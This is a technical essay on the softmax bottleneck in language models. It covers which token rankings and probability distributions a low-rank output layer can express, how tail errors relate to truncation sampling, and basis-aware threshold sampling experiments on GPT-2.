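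Grivas and colleagues built an exact test of whether a token can ever have the highest logit, and ran it on 7 language models and 143 translation models. For each token, the search starts with a hidden state equal to the token's own output vector. If another token has a higher logit, the algorithm reflects the hidden state across the plane where the two logits are equal, which reverses their order, and then checks again. If many reflections fail, a linear program either finds a hidden state that puts the token first or proves that there is none. Only 13 models, all of them translation models, had tokens that could never come first. These tokens were rare and noisy vocabulary entries, and the researchers did not expect them to affect translation quality.

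This result is unsurprising in a high-dimensional space. If the output vectors are random with length 1, d = 2,560 and V = 248,320, and h equals one of them, that token's logit is 1 and the highest of the others is only about 0.1. A token can have the highest logit as long as its output vector extends further than all the others in at least one direction, and with thousands of dimensions there are many such directions.

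But this test is weak for present purposes because it shows only whether a token can come first in some context. All four corners of the parallelogram pass, although "king" and "woman" cannot share first place. A token can also pass and still lie between two tokens that are plausible together.

### Whole rankings

The restriction is much more severe if the layer has to rank the entire vocabulary. With d = 2, all 6 rankings of three tokens are possible, but only 12 of the 24 rankings of four tokens are. As long as the output vectors have no special arrangement, the number of possible rankings depends only on V and d, and W determines which rankings those are.

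A model can produce only some of the possible rankings of its tokens, and Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, use this limit to identify models. A random matrix with seven tokens and hidden dimension d = 3 allows 352 of 5,040 rankings, or 7%. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a model can produce at most on the order of V^(2d) of the V! rankings. Pythia-70M, a small open model with d = 512 and V = 50,304, can produce fewer than 10^4,815 out of more than 10^214,000.

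Most of a full ranking is the order of extremely unlikely tokens, which hardly affects generated text. A more informative measure is how far down the list a given output matrix can reproduce a ranking. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues took 100 rankings that Pythia-70M had produced on ordinary text and tested whether other output matrices could put the top k tokens in exactly the right order, with every other token below them. For the matrix of a sister model trained on slightly different data, half of the rankings were out of reach at k = 370. For an untrained random matrix, this happened at a k below 100.

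They also tested one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, which has a hidden size of 4,096, on the output matrix of the model's assistant version. The ranking became unreachable at k = 2,481.

Trained matrices can put hundreds or even thousands of top tokens in a prescribed order, and they do this much better than random ones. The tests somewhat overstate this ability because each ranking came from a closely related model with the same kind of bottleneck, and real text might require rankings that neither model can produce. Putting tokens in the right order also doesn't guarantee that their probabilities are right.

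### Free ratios among up to d + 1 tokens

Tokens are affinely independent if no affine dependence holds among their output vectors alone. For m such tokens, the layer can produce any ratios between their probabilities. To see this, call the tokens 1 to m, choose the desired probabilities p₁, ..., pₘ, and write down the equations

(wᵢ − w₁) · h = log(pᵢ/p₁), for i = 2, ..., m

These are m − 1 linear equations in the d unknown entries of h. Affine independence means that the differences wᵢ − w₁ are linearly independent, so the equations always have a solution. At most d differences can be linearly independent, so m can be at most d + 1, which is 7,169 tokens for Kimi K3.

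The equations fix only the ratios, and the remaining tokens may take most of the probability. Three corners of a parallelogram are not on a line, so "king", "woman" and "queen" are affinely independent, and the layer can give them probabilities in the ratio 49 to 49 to 2. But the parallelogram equation then makes "man" about 600 times as likely as "queen", so after normalisation "man" has 92%, and "king" and "woman" have less than 4% each.

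To avoid this, the layer must also be able to lower the probability of every other token. It can do so if the output vectors of the suitable tokens form a face of the convex hull, meaning that some direction u has the same dot product with each of them and a smaller one with every other output vector. The sides of the parallelogram are faces, but its diagonals are not. Let v be a hidden state that gives the right ratios between the suitable tokens, and set h = v + t·u. Increasing t adds the same amount to the logits of all suitable tokens and less to the others, so the ratios stay the same while the probability of every other token shrinks toward zero.

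If the suitable tokens are affinely independent and form a face, the layer can come arbitrarily close to any distribution over them, including its zero probabilities for all other tokens. Getting the top tokens right then doesn't conflict with minimising the loss, because the layer can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value, the entropy of the true distribution.

### One likely token

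Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to match the most likely token's probability. They use their circle construction with a radius of 1 and set the hidden state to α times that token's output vector. If α is 0, every logit is 0 and every token has probability 1/V. As α grows, the top token's probability approaches 1, because each point on the circle has a larger dot product with itself than with any other point. The most likely token in any distribution has a probability of at least 1/V. Since the softmax is continuous, some value of α matches that probability exactly if it is below 1, and a large enough α comes arbitrarily close if it is 1.

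The proof doesn't control the probabilities of the other tokens. If the points are evenly spaced and the top token should have 50%, its two neighbours on the circle get about 23% each, whichever tokens they are. The hidden state also has to be extremely large. With V = 248,320, its norm would be about 2.5 billion, and a tiny error in its direction would put the wrong token first. Godey and Artzi also choose the matrix specifically for the proof, and there is no reason to expect training to produce it. The result rules out a blanket claim that low rank must distort the top probability, but it doesn't describe how a real last layer works.

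### Several likely tokens

On a circle, only neighbouring tokens can share the top probability and exclude the rest. More dimensions allow more combinations. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, find the minimum number of dimensions a layer needs to divide the probability equally among any k tokens and leave almost nothing for the others. If V is at least 2k + 2 and larger than d, one output matrix can do this for every choice of k tokens if and only if d is at least 2k.

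The proof that 2k dimensions are enough gives each token its own number t and the output vector (t, t², ..., t^d). The logit w · h is then a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the entries of h. To select k tokens with numbers t₁, ..., tₖ, choose h so that the logit equals a constant minus

(t − t₁)² (t − t₂)² ... (t − tₖ)²

This product has degree 2k, is zero for the k selected tokens and positive for all others. The selected tokens therefore tie for the highest logit, and scaling up h drives the other tokens' probabilities toward zero. Since any d + 1 of these vectors are affinely independent, the layer can also give the k tokens unequal probabilities.

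Zucchet and colleagues use Radon's theorem for the other direction. If d is less than 2k, any d + 2 output vectors split into two groups with overlapping convex hulls, and the smaller group has at most k members. A weighted average of the logits in one group then equals a weighted average of the logits in the other, so the tokens in the smaller group can never all rank above those in the larger one. The parallelogram is the case with d = 2.

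The polynomial construction is extremely fragile because the gap between selected and unselected tokens shrinks very quickly as k grows, and real networks compute hidden states with limited precision. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also prove that, even with small errors in the hidden state, random output vectors suffice if d is at least some constant times k log(V/k).

A LessWrong post, *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, outlines how Basri and Jacobs prove their result for random matrices. They take a random matrix and a random set of m tokens, give a formula for a hidden state that assigns all m tokens the same logit, and show that the other tokens very probably have lower logits.

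We can roughly estimate the largest number of tokens, m, that a hidden state of dimension d can rank above the rest of a vocabulary of size V. Suppose the output vectors are random with length about 1, and h is the shortest hidden state that gives each of the m chosen tokens a logit of 1. The other tokens' logits then scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about √(m/(d − m)), and the highest of them is about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above 0. The chosen tokens therefore have the highest logits as long as m is below about d/(1 + 2 ln V).

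| Model | Hidden size d | Most tokens with free ratios (d + 1) | Largest k for every set of k tokens, with an ideal matrix (d/2) | Typical set of tokens, random matrix (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,560 | 2,561 | 1,280 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 2,881 | 1,440 | 110 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 7,169 | 3,584 | 290 |

A trained matrix probably does better than the last column on sets of tokens that occur together in text, because it has to serve only those sets and training can arrange the vectors to suit them. There may also be a better hidden state for a given set than the one used in the calculation.

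Whether the earlier layers can compute the right hidden state is a separate question. According to the LessWrong post, a trained network is unlikely to learn the formula in Basri and Jacobs's proof, because it requires inverting a different matrix for every set of tokens. The post describes a simpler method that a small network learned. The network received the sum of the vectors for a few chosen tokens and had to give each of those tokens the same probability. It assigned each token a pattern of a few active positions and combined the patterns of the chosen tokens. A token gets the top logit if all its positions are active in the combined pattern. Bloom filters, a standard data structure for storing sets, work the same way.

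This method always includes every chosen token, but it occasionally includes a wrong one as well, when the chosen tokens together cover all of its positions. In those cases the wrong token received about as much probability as the chosen ones, and tokens with only one uncovered position also received some. The post shows that a network can learn to produce most of the required distributions and still fail on particular combinations of tokens, with the error concentrated on a few tokens. It offers no evidence that large language models use this mechanism.

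### Where the risk remains

The softmax bottleneck rarely distorts predictions in contexts with one near-certain continuation. A model with thousands of hidden dimensions can nearly always score a token such as "light" in the rainbow example far above all others. If the model gives too much probability to unsuitable words in such a context, the more likely causes are a hidden state whose norm is too small or training that stopped too early.

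The risk of distortion grows with the number of plausible tokens. After "The", for example, top-p sampling keeps several times as many tokens as even the largest GPT-2 model has hidden dimensions. The output layer cannot set that many ratios independently, let alone keep the probability of every other token low. Zucchet and colleagues find that small models put more probability on unsuitable tokens when the next token is harder to predict, though hidden size is only one of the reasons they give.

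The softmax bottleneck can also distort the probabilities when only two tokens are plausible, if the output vectors of unsuitable tokens lie between theirs. This is most likely when the text names two alternatives that the model does not usually treat as interchangeable, such as the king and the woman. The unsuitable tokens that gain probability will often be related to the suitable ones, as "queen" and "man" are. They may be wrong in the context, but they are grammatical, so this arrangement better explains a confused choice between nouns than an "of" after "The cat sat on the".

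## The proof that connects tail errors to truncation sampling

Truncation makes sampled text much better, and a proof by Finlayson and colleagues shows how it can do so. They suggest that the errors truncation removes come partly from the softmax bottleneck. The proof is correct, but it applies to errors of any origin, and unless the model is already almost perfect, it doesn't cover the cut-offs that people use.

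### The degeneration puzzle

Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 continuations of web documents with GPT-2 Large, each up to 200 tokens, and computed the model's perplexity on the results. A perfect model, sampled without truncation, would produce text with the same perplexity as human text.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts that end in a loop | HUSE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.4 | 0.3% | – |
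| Most likely token every time | 1.5 | 73.7% | – |
| Full distribution | 22.7 | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% | 0.97 |

Sampling from the full distribution avoids loops but produces nonsense. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales mentions the migration of the "umidauda", an animal that does not exist. The HUSE score is higher when a classifier is worse at distinguishing generated text from human text using human ratings and the model's probabilities. Truncated text would have scored nearly zero because human writers use tokens that truncation makes impossible. The researchers therefore mixed 10% of the full distribution back in before computing the score.

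The problem is less severe in larger versions of GPT-2. Hewitt and colleagues report scores on MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to human text with a maximum of 1. Top-p raises the score from 0.589 to 0.874 for the smallest version and from 0.882 to 0.944 for the largest.

### How small errors add up

If unsuitable tokens hold 1% of the probability at every step, a 200-token text avoids them all only about 13% of the time. If truncation cuts their share to 0.01%, the figure rises to 98%.

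An unsuitable token also harms what follows, because the program adds it to the context. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words. They mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. As soon as the program drew a word that had never followed the previous four, the model had no counts for the next context. Only the uniform distribution remained, so the text turned into a string of random words.

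Neural networks generalise to new contexts and so recover more often, but they also drift. Braverman, Chen and colleagues found that the entropy of GPT-2's predictions rises as it generates more text (*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, 2019). Cao, Valiant and Liang found the same in base models with up to 72 billion parameters (*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, 2025). On human text, the same models' loss per token stays flat or falls slightly.

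### From underestimation to a cut-off

If a model never overestimated a probability by more than some amount τ, it would give every unsuitable token a probability of at most τ. Discarding every token at or below τ would then remove all unsuitable tokens, but such a τ is difficult to find.

Finlayson and colleagues derive it from the opposite error. They assume that the model never underestimates a log-probability by more than δ, so that p̂ᵢ ≥ e^(−δ) p*ᵢ for every token. Their Theorem 1 states that the model then overestimates no probability by more than 1 − e^(−δ). The proof has three steps:

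1. Both distributions add up to 1, so any probability the model adds to token i must come from the other tokens: p̂ᵢ − p*ᵢ = Σₖ (p*ₖ − p̂ₖ), where the sum runs over all tokens except i.
2. By assumption, p̂ₖ is at least e^(−δ) p*ₖ, so each term of the sum is at most (1 − e^(−δ)) p*ₖ.
3. The true probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − p*ᵢ. The overestimate is therefore at most (1 − e^(−δ))(1 − p*ᵢ), which is at most 1 − e^(−δ).

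Corollary 1 follows directly. With a cut-off of 1 − e^(−δ) or higher, truncation discards every token outside the support.

In the toy model from the earlier sections, the true probabilities of tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.70 and 0.30, and the model's are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The model underestimates token 3 the most. Its true probability is 1.76 times the model's, so e^δ = 1.76 and the cut-off is 1 − 1/1.76, or 0.43. As the proof guarantees, this cut-off removes the impossible token 1, but it also removes token 3, which occurs 30% of the time.

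The corollary applies to most truncation methods in use. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists twelve rules, ten of which keep the highest-ranked tokens and discard the rest, which amounts to choosing a cut-off for each context. The exceptions are locally typical sampling and a recent method called Top-W. Finlayson and colleagues regard the different ways of setting the cut-off as guesses about where the model's errors are smaller.

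### How accurate the model would have to be

The proof uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1. It does not involve the output matrix or the hidden size, so it also holds for a full-rank model whose errors come from too little data or training. The success of truncation is therefore not evidence for the bottleneck.

The rank theorem shows that the bottleneck must cause some error, which can explain why δ is above zero, but the corollary needs an upper limit on δ. Finlayson and colleagues get one by assuming that the model's table of log-probabilities approximates the true one reasonably well. Without that assumption, the only limit they prove is the negative of the lowest log-probability the model assigns. For a model that gives all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equal probability, this limit is δ = 10.8, and the resulting cut-off of 0.99998 would discard every token.

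The cut-offs that work best in practice are far lower. When Finlayson and colleagues tuned epsilon sampling on the four sizes of GPT-2, the best values were 0.0003 and 0.0009. For the corollary to cover a cut-off of 0.0009, the model must not underestimate any token by more than about 0.09% of its true probability. For example, a token with a true probability of 50% would have to get at least 49.95%.

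A model that accurate would hardly need truncation. The suitable tokens together keep at least e^(−δ) of the probability, so the unsuitable ones hold at most 1 − e^(−δ), or 0.09% in this case. A 200-token text sampled without truncation would contain none of them at least 83% of the time. In the example where unsuitable tokens hold 1%, the guaranteed cut-off is at least 0.01, eleven times the practical one. Low cut-offs presumably work because the unsuitable probability is spread over thousands of tokens, each below the cut-off. The theorem's guarantee must also hold if one token has all of that probability.

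The bound also depends on the single worst underestimate, however rare the token is. Suppose a suitable token has a true probability of one in a million and the model gives it a tenth of that. This error adds about a millionth of a nat to the loss but raises the guaranteed cut-off to at least 0.9.

Total variation distance gives a tighter bound. It equals the sum of all the model's overestimates, so no single overestimate can exceed it, and a cut-off at that distance is always safe. In the toy model this lowers the cut-off from 0.43 to 0.33.

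*Decoding Game* (Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski, 2024) builds a general account of truncation on the same distance. It treats text generation as a game in which one player chooses a distribution to sample from, and an opponent then chooses the true distribution from those within a distance r of the model's. The first player's score is the average true log-probability of the sampled token, which the opponent tries to minimize. If the first player might sample a token to which the model gives probability r or less, the opponent can set that token's true probability to zero, making the score minus infinity. The first player must therefore discard all such tokens, as long as others remain. The paper proves that truncating and rescaling is a first-order approximation to the best strategy.

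This argument does not need the bottleneck either. Chen and colleagues doubt that it can account for the full range of causes of overestimation.

### The suitable tokens that a cut-off discards

Corollary 1 guarantees that every token above the cut-off is suitable, but it doesn't limit how many suitable tokens fall below it. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by running five open models over fiction, Wikipedia articles and news, and counting how often a truncation rule would have discarded the writer's actual next token.

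| Rule | Writers' tokens discarded | Model's probability discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 8% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 6.7% | 6% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 4% |

Truncation mainly discards tokens in content words. In a separate test on three sizes of GPT-2, top-k sampling with k = 50 discarded 24.4% of the tokens in content words and 2.7% of those in function words such as "the" and "of".

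The two columns of the table are nearly equal, which is hard to reconcile with the usual view that models overestimate the tail. If the model gave tail tokens far too much probability, human writers would use them less often than it predicts, but they use them slightly more often.

Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that this match does not prove the models accurate, because errors within the tail can cancel. Suppose that the 6% below the cut-off consists of 1% on unsuitable tokens and 5% on suitable ones that should have 6.7%. The total would be about right, but a program sampling 200 tokens from the full distribution would have an 87% chance of picking at least one unsuitable token. Truncation would remove that 1%, along with every suitable token in the tail. This can be worthwhile for coherence, since a text can do without any particular rare word.

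### Truncation as desmoothing

Hewitt and colleagues have a different explanation of the errors. They describe the model's distribution as a mixture:

p̂ = λp* + (1 − λ)Q

Here Q is a smoothing distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary roughly the same probability, between (1 − u)/V and (1 + u)/V for some small u. The weight λ is close to 1 and can differ between contexts. Truncation removes the tokens whose probability comes only from Q, which approximately undoes the smoothing.

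This is the hedging described earlier, and training rewards it regardless of the last layer's rank. Suppose a model with GPT-2's vocabulary would give an unexpected token a probability of one in a trillion, for a loss of 27.6. With 1% uniform smoothing, the token gets about one in five million and the loss is 15.4. The smoothing adds only 0.01 to the loss on every other token, so it lowers the average loss if such tokens occur more than about once in 1,200 tokens. Hewitt and colleagues add that developers often train on each text only once, so the model always has to predict text it has not seen.

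Under the desmoothing account, an unsuitable token has probability at most (1 + u)(1 − λ)/V. Hewitt and colleagues suggest 0.8 as an example lower bound for λ, which gives a limit of about 0.000004 for GPT-2 when u is small. A cut-off of 0.0009 is more than 200 times as high, so it would remove all unsuitable tokens even if the smoothing were quite uneven. The account therefore justifies practical cut-offs for a model with substantial errors, which Corollary 1 cannot do.

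The two sets of assumptions are closely related. The condition p̂ᵢ ≥ e^(−δ) p*ᵢ holds for every token exactly when p̂ is a mixture of p* and a distribution Q, with weight λ = e^(−δ) on p*. Finlayson and colleagues leave Q unrestricted, so all its probability could fall on one unsuitable token, which makes the safe cut-off 1 − λ. Hewitt and colleagues assume that Q is nearly uniform, which divides the cut-off by almost V. For λ = 0.8, the cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.000004. The cut-off therefore depends heavily on the shape of Q in practice, and the softmax bottleneck and smoothing suggest different shapes.

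### Where the two accounts differ

| | Near-uniform smoothing | Softmax bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable tokens that gain probability | All of them, by similar tiny amounts | Mainly those with output vectors near or between those of suitable tokens |
| Ranking | Almost unchanged | An unsuitable token can outrank a suitable one |
| Ratios between likely tokens | Almost unchanged | Can change |
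| Contexts with many plausible tokens | Smaller errors | Larger errors |
| Longer hidden state, same data | No direct effect | Smaller errors |

The fourth row reflects an assumption that Hewitt and colleagues call "probably the most tenuous" in their argument. They reason that a flat distribution, such as the one after "The", is based on many observed continuations, so the model needs less smoothing. Eta sampling lowers its cut-off in flat distributions for this reason.

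The ranking of individual tokens gives some support to the bottleneck explanation. After "Taylor", GPT-2 gives the fragment "Sw" a probability of 0.0022 and the surname "Hanson" 0.0017. Finlayson and colleagues think "Sw" probably scores so high because its output vector resembles that of "Swift", the most likely continuation. The probability of "Sw" is about 550 times the limit for uniform smoothing with λ = 0.8. But "Sw" can also begin a longer surname, so some of its probability may be warranted. The output layer might also have learned to give similar tokens similar scores because this was useful in training, even where it had enough dimensions to separate them.

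The results of Garcés Arias and colleagues count against heavy uniform smoothing. Nearly all of a uniform distribution falls below a cut-off of 0.0009, so 20% smoothing would put at least 20% of the model's probability there, but the measured figure is 6%. Even 1% smoothing would make the model's tail about 0.9 percentage points larger than the writers' tail, whereas the model's actual tail is slightly smaller. The test texts may differ enough from the training data to hide a small excess, but the results rule out a large one on average. The bottleneck account is compatible with these figures because it allows probability to move from suitable to unsuitable tokens within the tail.

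Comparisons across model sizes suggest that the bottleneck is not the main cause of the drift. Cao and colleagues measured drift as the gap between the entropy of generated text and the loss on human text in four model families. If the bottleneck caused most of it, larger models should drift much less, because their hidden states are several times as long. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the gap hardly shrank with size. In the two newer families, it fell roughly as size to the power −0.13, so a model ten times as large still had about three quarters of the gap. On computer code, it fell considerably faster, with an exponent of about −0.35.

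They attribute the difference to how often rare items occur. In their simplified theory, generation derails when the model produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the item at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, the probability of producing such a token scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training examples. Since α is about 1 for ordinary text, more data barely helps. For code, α is about 1.5, which predicts an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured value. This finite-data explanation is similar to that of Hewitt and colleagues, although it rests on three datasets. The comparison does not rule out a contribution from the bottleneck, because even the largest models have far fewer hidden dimensions than tokens in their vocabulary.

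### Whether truncation hides the bottleneck

Researchers proposed several high-rank output layers after 2017, but developers kept the ordinary softmax. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that high-rank models may have seemed unnecessary because nearly everyone uses truncation sampling, which already removes much of the error the bottleneck causes. They support this by showing that top-p, eta or epsilon sampling raises the rank of GPT-2 XL's log-probabilities far above its usual limit of 1,600.

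The increase in rank is weak evidence that truncation brings the distributions closer to the true ones, because almost any irregular change to a table raises its rank. Setting the probabilities of randomly chosen tokens to zero in each context would also raise the rank, but it would make the distributions worse.

The suggestion also fails to explain why high-rank layers did not outperform standard layers on training loss. Developers compute that loss from the full distribution, so truncation cannot hide errors there. Applying truncation would make the loss infinite, since a cut-off of 0.0009 gives zero probability to about one in fifteen of the tokens people write. If the bottleneck added a lot to the loss, a layer without it would have reduced the loss substantially, whatever the sampling method. Izzo found that, on the contexts tested, even the largest models in the study were much further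 from the observed frequencies than the rank limit requires, so most of the error in those contexts must come from elsewhere in the network or from training.

Truncation could still hide tail errors that damage generated text but barely affect the loss. Putting one percent of probability on unsuitable tokens can raise the loss by as little as 0.01 nats per token, yet without truncation it ruins most 200-token texts. A developer who compared two models by their loss and then sampled from both with top-p might never notice that one put less probability on unsuitable tokens. This is the most plausible version of the suggestion, but it applies to every source of tail error, not just the softmax bottleneck.

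The argument also applies less well to assistants than to base models. Cao and colleagues found that training a model as an assistant lowers entropy much as a lower temperature does, and lowers it too far in the largest models. Moonshot's use of Kimi K3 without truncation on agentic tasks suggests that this later training can remove much of the need for truncation seen in GPT-2. When programs truncate, the exact rule may matter little. Khanbayov and Kurban compared eight pairs of settings on school mathematics problems with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and accuracy never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points.

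Truncation cannot correct bottleneck errors among the tokens it keeps, because it rescales all their probabilities by the same factor. This is the right correction for uniform smoothing, but it leaves wrong ratios unchanged. In the parallelogram example, a cut-off low enough to keep "king" and "woman" also keeps "queen" and "man", which the model gives the same probability, so half of the draws are still wrong.

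## Decoding experiments on whether removing the predicted errors improves text

Ordinary truncation removes tail errors whatever their cause. A more specific test of the softmax bottleneck would use the output matrix to identify the errors a bottleneck should cause, remove them, and check whether the text improves. Finlayson and colleagues developed a method for this, basis-aware threshold (BAT) sampling, and tested it on GPT-2.

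### Working back from the model's distribution

An ideally trained model satisfies Wᵀp̂ = Wᵀp*, which means that the average output vector is the same under the predicted distribution p̂ as under the true distribution p*. Anyone who has the model knows W and p̂, and can therefore narrow p* down to the distributions with the same average output vector as p̂. If all of these distributions give a token nonzero probability, the token is in the support of p*; otherwise, it may be unsuitable.

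In a real model, far too many distributions have the right average for that condition to be useful on its own. BAT sampling therefore adds the assumption behind Theorem 1, that the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ. Each token's true probability is then at most e^δ times the model's.

To test token i, a solver looks for a distribution p that meets all of these conditions:

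- pᵢ = 0
- the probabilities add up to 1
- 0 ≤ pⱼ ≤ e^δ p̂ⱼ for every token j (the threshold constraints)
- Wᵀp = Wᵀp̂ (the basis-aware constraints)

Every condition is a linear equation or inequality, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers can handle. The decoder draws a token from p̂ and runs the program. If the solver finds a solution, the decoder rejects the token and draws again. If there is no solution, the token must be in the support, and the decoder accepts it.

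Without the basis-aware constraints, this is ordinary threshold sampling. The other tokens' probabilities can sum to at most e^δ(1 − p̂ᵢ), so token i can have zero probability only if that bound is at least 1. This happens exactly when p̂ᵢ is at most 1 − e^(−δ), the cut-off from Corollary 1.

The extra constraints can only remove solutions, so at the same δ, BAT sampling keeps every token that an ordinary threshold keeps, and sometimes more. It needs a larger δ to drop any of those tokens, and then relies on the output vectors to identify suitable tokens below the higher cut-off.

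### The toy model again

In the three-token toy model, p̂ is (0.33, 0.50, 0.17). Finlayson and colleagues set e^δ to 1.9, which caps the true probabilities at 0.63, 0.95 and 0.32.

The distributions with the right average form a line segment from (0, 0.70, 0.30) to (0.78, 0.22, 0). The first endpoint is within all three caps, so token 1's true probability might be zero, and the decoder rejects it. Token 3 has zero probability only at the second endpoint, which is not allowed because it gives token 1 a probability of 0.78, above its cap. The decoder therefore keeps token 3. It also keeps token 2, which has a positive probability everywhere on the segment.

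| Token | Model's probability | Threshold constraints only (cut-off 0.47) | Basis-aware constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 2 | 0.50 | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | 0.17 | rejected | rejected | kept |

Only the combination keeps token 3. It also rejects token 1, which no threshold could do while keeping token 3, because token 1 is about twice as likely.

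Any value of e^δ between about 1.8 and 2.3 gives the result in the table. A lower value rules out the true distribution, (0, 0.70, 0.30), so the decoder accepts the impossible token 1. A higher value makes it also reject token 3.

The method also depends on how well the model is trained. Suppose the true distribution is (0.6, 0.4, 0), with an average output number of 0.614, and an imperfectly trained model still outputs (0.33, 0.50, 0.17), with an average of 0.585. The true distribution satisfies the caps but not the basis-aware constraint. BAT sampling then accepts token 3, which never occurs, whereas the threshold alone would have rejected it.

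### Making the program affordable

The full program has one variable per vocabulary token and one basis-aware constraint per hidden dimension, or 1,600 such constraints for GPT-2 XL. No open-source solver that Finlayson and colleagues tried could solve it in reasonable time. The one commercial solver that could solve it in under a minute was still too slow for generating text.

Finlayson and colleagues reduced the number of basis-aware constraints with the singular value decomposition, which replaces the columns of W with perpendicular ones ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. They typically kept only the first 20. Dropping constraints enlarges the set of solutions, so at a given δ the decoder may reject more tokens but never accepts new ones.

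This cut the time for one program to about a second. The decoder can also accept any token above the cut-off without running the program. Most draws are above the cut-off, so it ran the program only about once in ten draws, which took an average of 0.1 seconds per token.

That is still slow. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) measured about 25 milliseconds per token for Llama-3-8B on one graphics processor, and top-p added less than one millisecond. The hardware and software differ, but BAT sampling would clearly take longer than the model. Listing every token that BAT sampling would keep in a single context would take even longer. At a second per program, checking GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would take about 14 hours.

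### Which tokens it keeps

Finlayson and colleagues compared eta sampling with BA-eta, a version of BAT sampling that derives δ from the eta cut-off. These are some of the decisions for GPT-2:

| Context | Token | Probability | Eta | BA-eta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Sw | 0.0022 | kept | rejected |
| Taylor | Hanson | 0.0017 | rejected | kept |
| Taylor | Kits | 0.0011 | rejected | kept |
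| Taylor | Martin | 0.0011 | rejected | rejected |
| My name is | Stewart | 0.00013 | kept | rejected |
| My name is | Maxwell | 0.00012 | rejected | kept |
| My name | (comma) | 0.0010 | rejected | rejected |
| My name | Is | 0.0005 | rejected | kept |
| The capital of Ghana is | Kum | 0.0007 | rejected | kept |

The method does best in the "Taylor" rows. "Sw" fails, probably because its probability can be reassigned to "Swift", which has a probability of 0.43. "Kits" passes, and it begins the surname of the actor Taylor Kitsch.

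Other decisions look arbitrary. The decoder treats "Stewart" and "Maxwell" differently, though they are equally good names with almost the same probability. After "My name", it accepts a capitalised "Is" and rejects a comma, though the comma is grammatical and twice as likely.

These cases arise because the program rejects any token that other tokens can replace without changing the average output vector, even if the token is suitable. It more easily accepts a token with an unusual output vector, whether or not the token makes sense.

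The Ghana example shows a different weakness, which is that a token can have nonzero true probability and still make the text bad. Eta sampling keeps only "Acc", the start of "Accra", while BA-eta also keeps "Kum", presumably the start of "Kumasi", Ghana's second city. Someone on the internet may well have mistakenly written "Kumasi" in this context. If so, "Kum" is in the support of the true distribution, and BA-eta is correct to accept it by the method's own standard.

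### The GPT-2 pilot

The main experiment used all four sizes of GPT-2. Finlayson and colleagues had the models continue 5,000 openings of 35 tokens each from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. They scored the continuations with MAUVE, the automatic measure of similarity to human text, here on a scale up to 100.

In a comparison like this, a method can easily score better just because it is stricter or looser than its rival. Every truncation rule discards some of the tokens that writers use, a loss that Garcés Arias and colleagues measured. Finlayson and colleagues equalised this loss by running the rules over 10,000 tokens of human text and choosing the BAT setting that rejected the same share as the ordinary rule.

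At the settings that worked best for the ordinary rules, no method won consistently across model sizes. BA-eta beat eta sampling on the two larger models and did particularly well on GPT-2 Large. With stricter settings, closer to always picking the most likely token, BA-eta won at every size:

| GPT-2 size | Hidden size | Eta | BA-eta | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 768 | 85.0 ± 1.4 | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
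| Medium | 1,024 | 90.4 ± 0.1 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Large | 1,280 | 86.0 ± 0.5 | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 2.4 |
| XL | 1,600 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 89.6 ± 0.4 | 2.5 |

In slides from January 2024, Finlayson and colleagues call this table "the smoking gun". They also varied the number of basis-aware constraints on GPT-2 XL from zero to about 30, matching the rejection rate each time. MAUVE scores rose as they added constraints, and they regard this increase as direct evidence that correcting for the bottleneck reduces errors.

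Human readers saw much less of a difference. Paid annotators compared pairs of continuations of the same opening. At an eta setting of 0.002, they preferred BA-eta in 43% of pairs and eta in 38%, with the rest tied. At the stricter setting of 0.024, the split was 48% to 47%. Distinguishing the first result from chance would take roughly 1,200 comparisons, and the second would take more than 30,000. The preference was weaker at the stricter setting, even though BA-eta's advantage on MAUVE was most consistent at strict settings. This may be partly because annotators saw only one continuation per method and could not judge variety, which MAUVE takes into account.

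Combining the method with top-p sampling gave significantly worse results in early trials, and Finlayson and colleagues dropped that version. Combining it with epsilon sampling at strict settings sometimes left no acceptable token. An ordinary threshold method can then fall back on the most likely token, but a decoder that repeatedly draws and rejects tokens has no built-in stopping point. Limiting the number of attempts is possible, but it still takes a lot of computation and the text tends to get worse.

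### Whether the gain comes from the bottleneck

The pilot shows that output vectors contain useful information about which unlikely tokens to keep. It is weaker evidence that the bottleneck caused the errors.

The main difficulty is that the decoder uses only 20 constraints to keep the computation manageable, so it requires p and p̂ to agree only on 20 coarse averages. A model with a full-rank output layer and too little training data might also get these averages about right while spreading some probability over unsuitable tokens. The same program could then improve that model's text without a bottleneck being involved. Running BAT sampling on a full-rank model would separate the two explanations, but the pilot did not include one.

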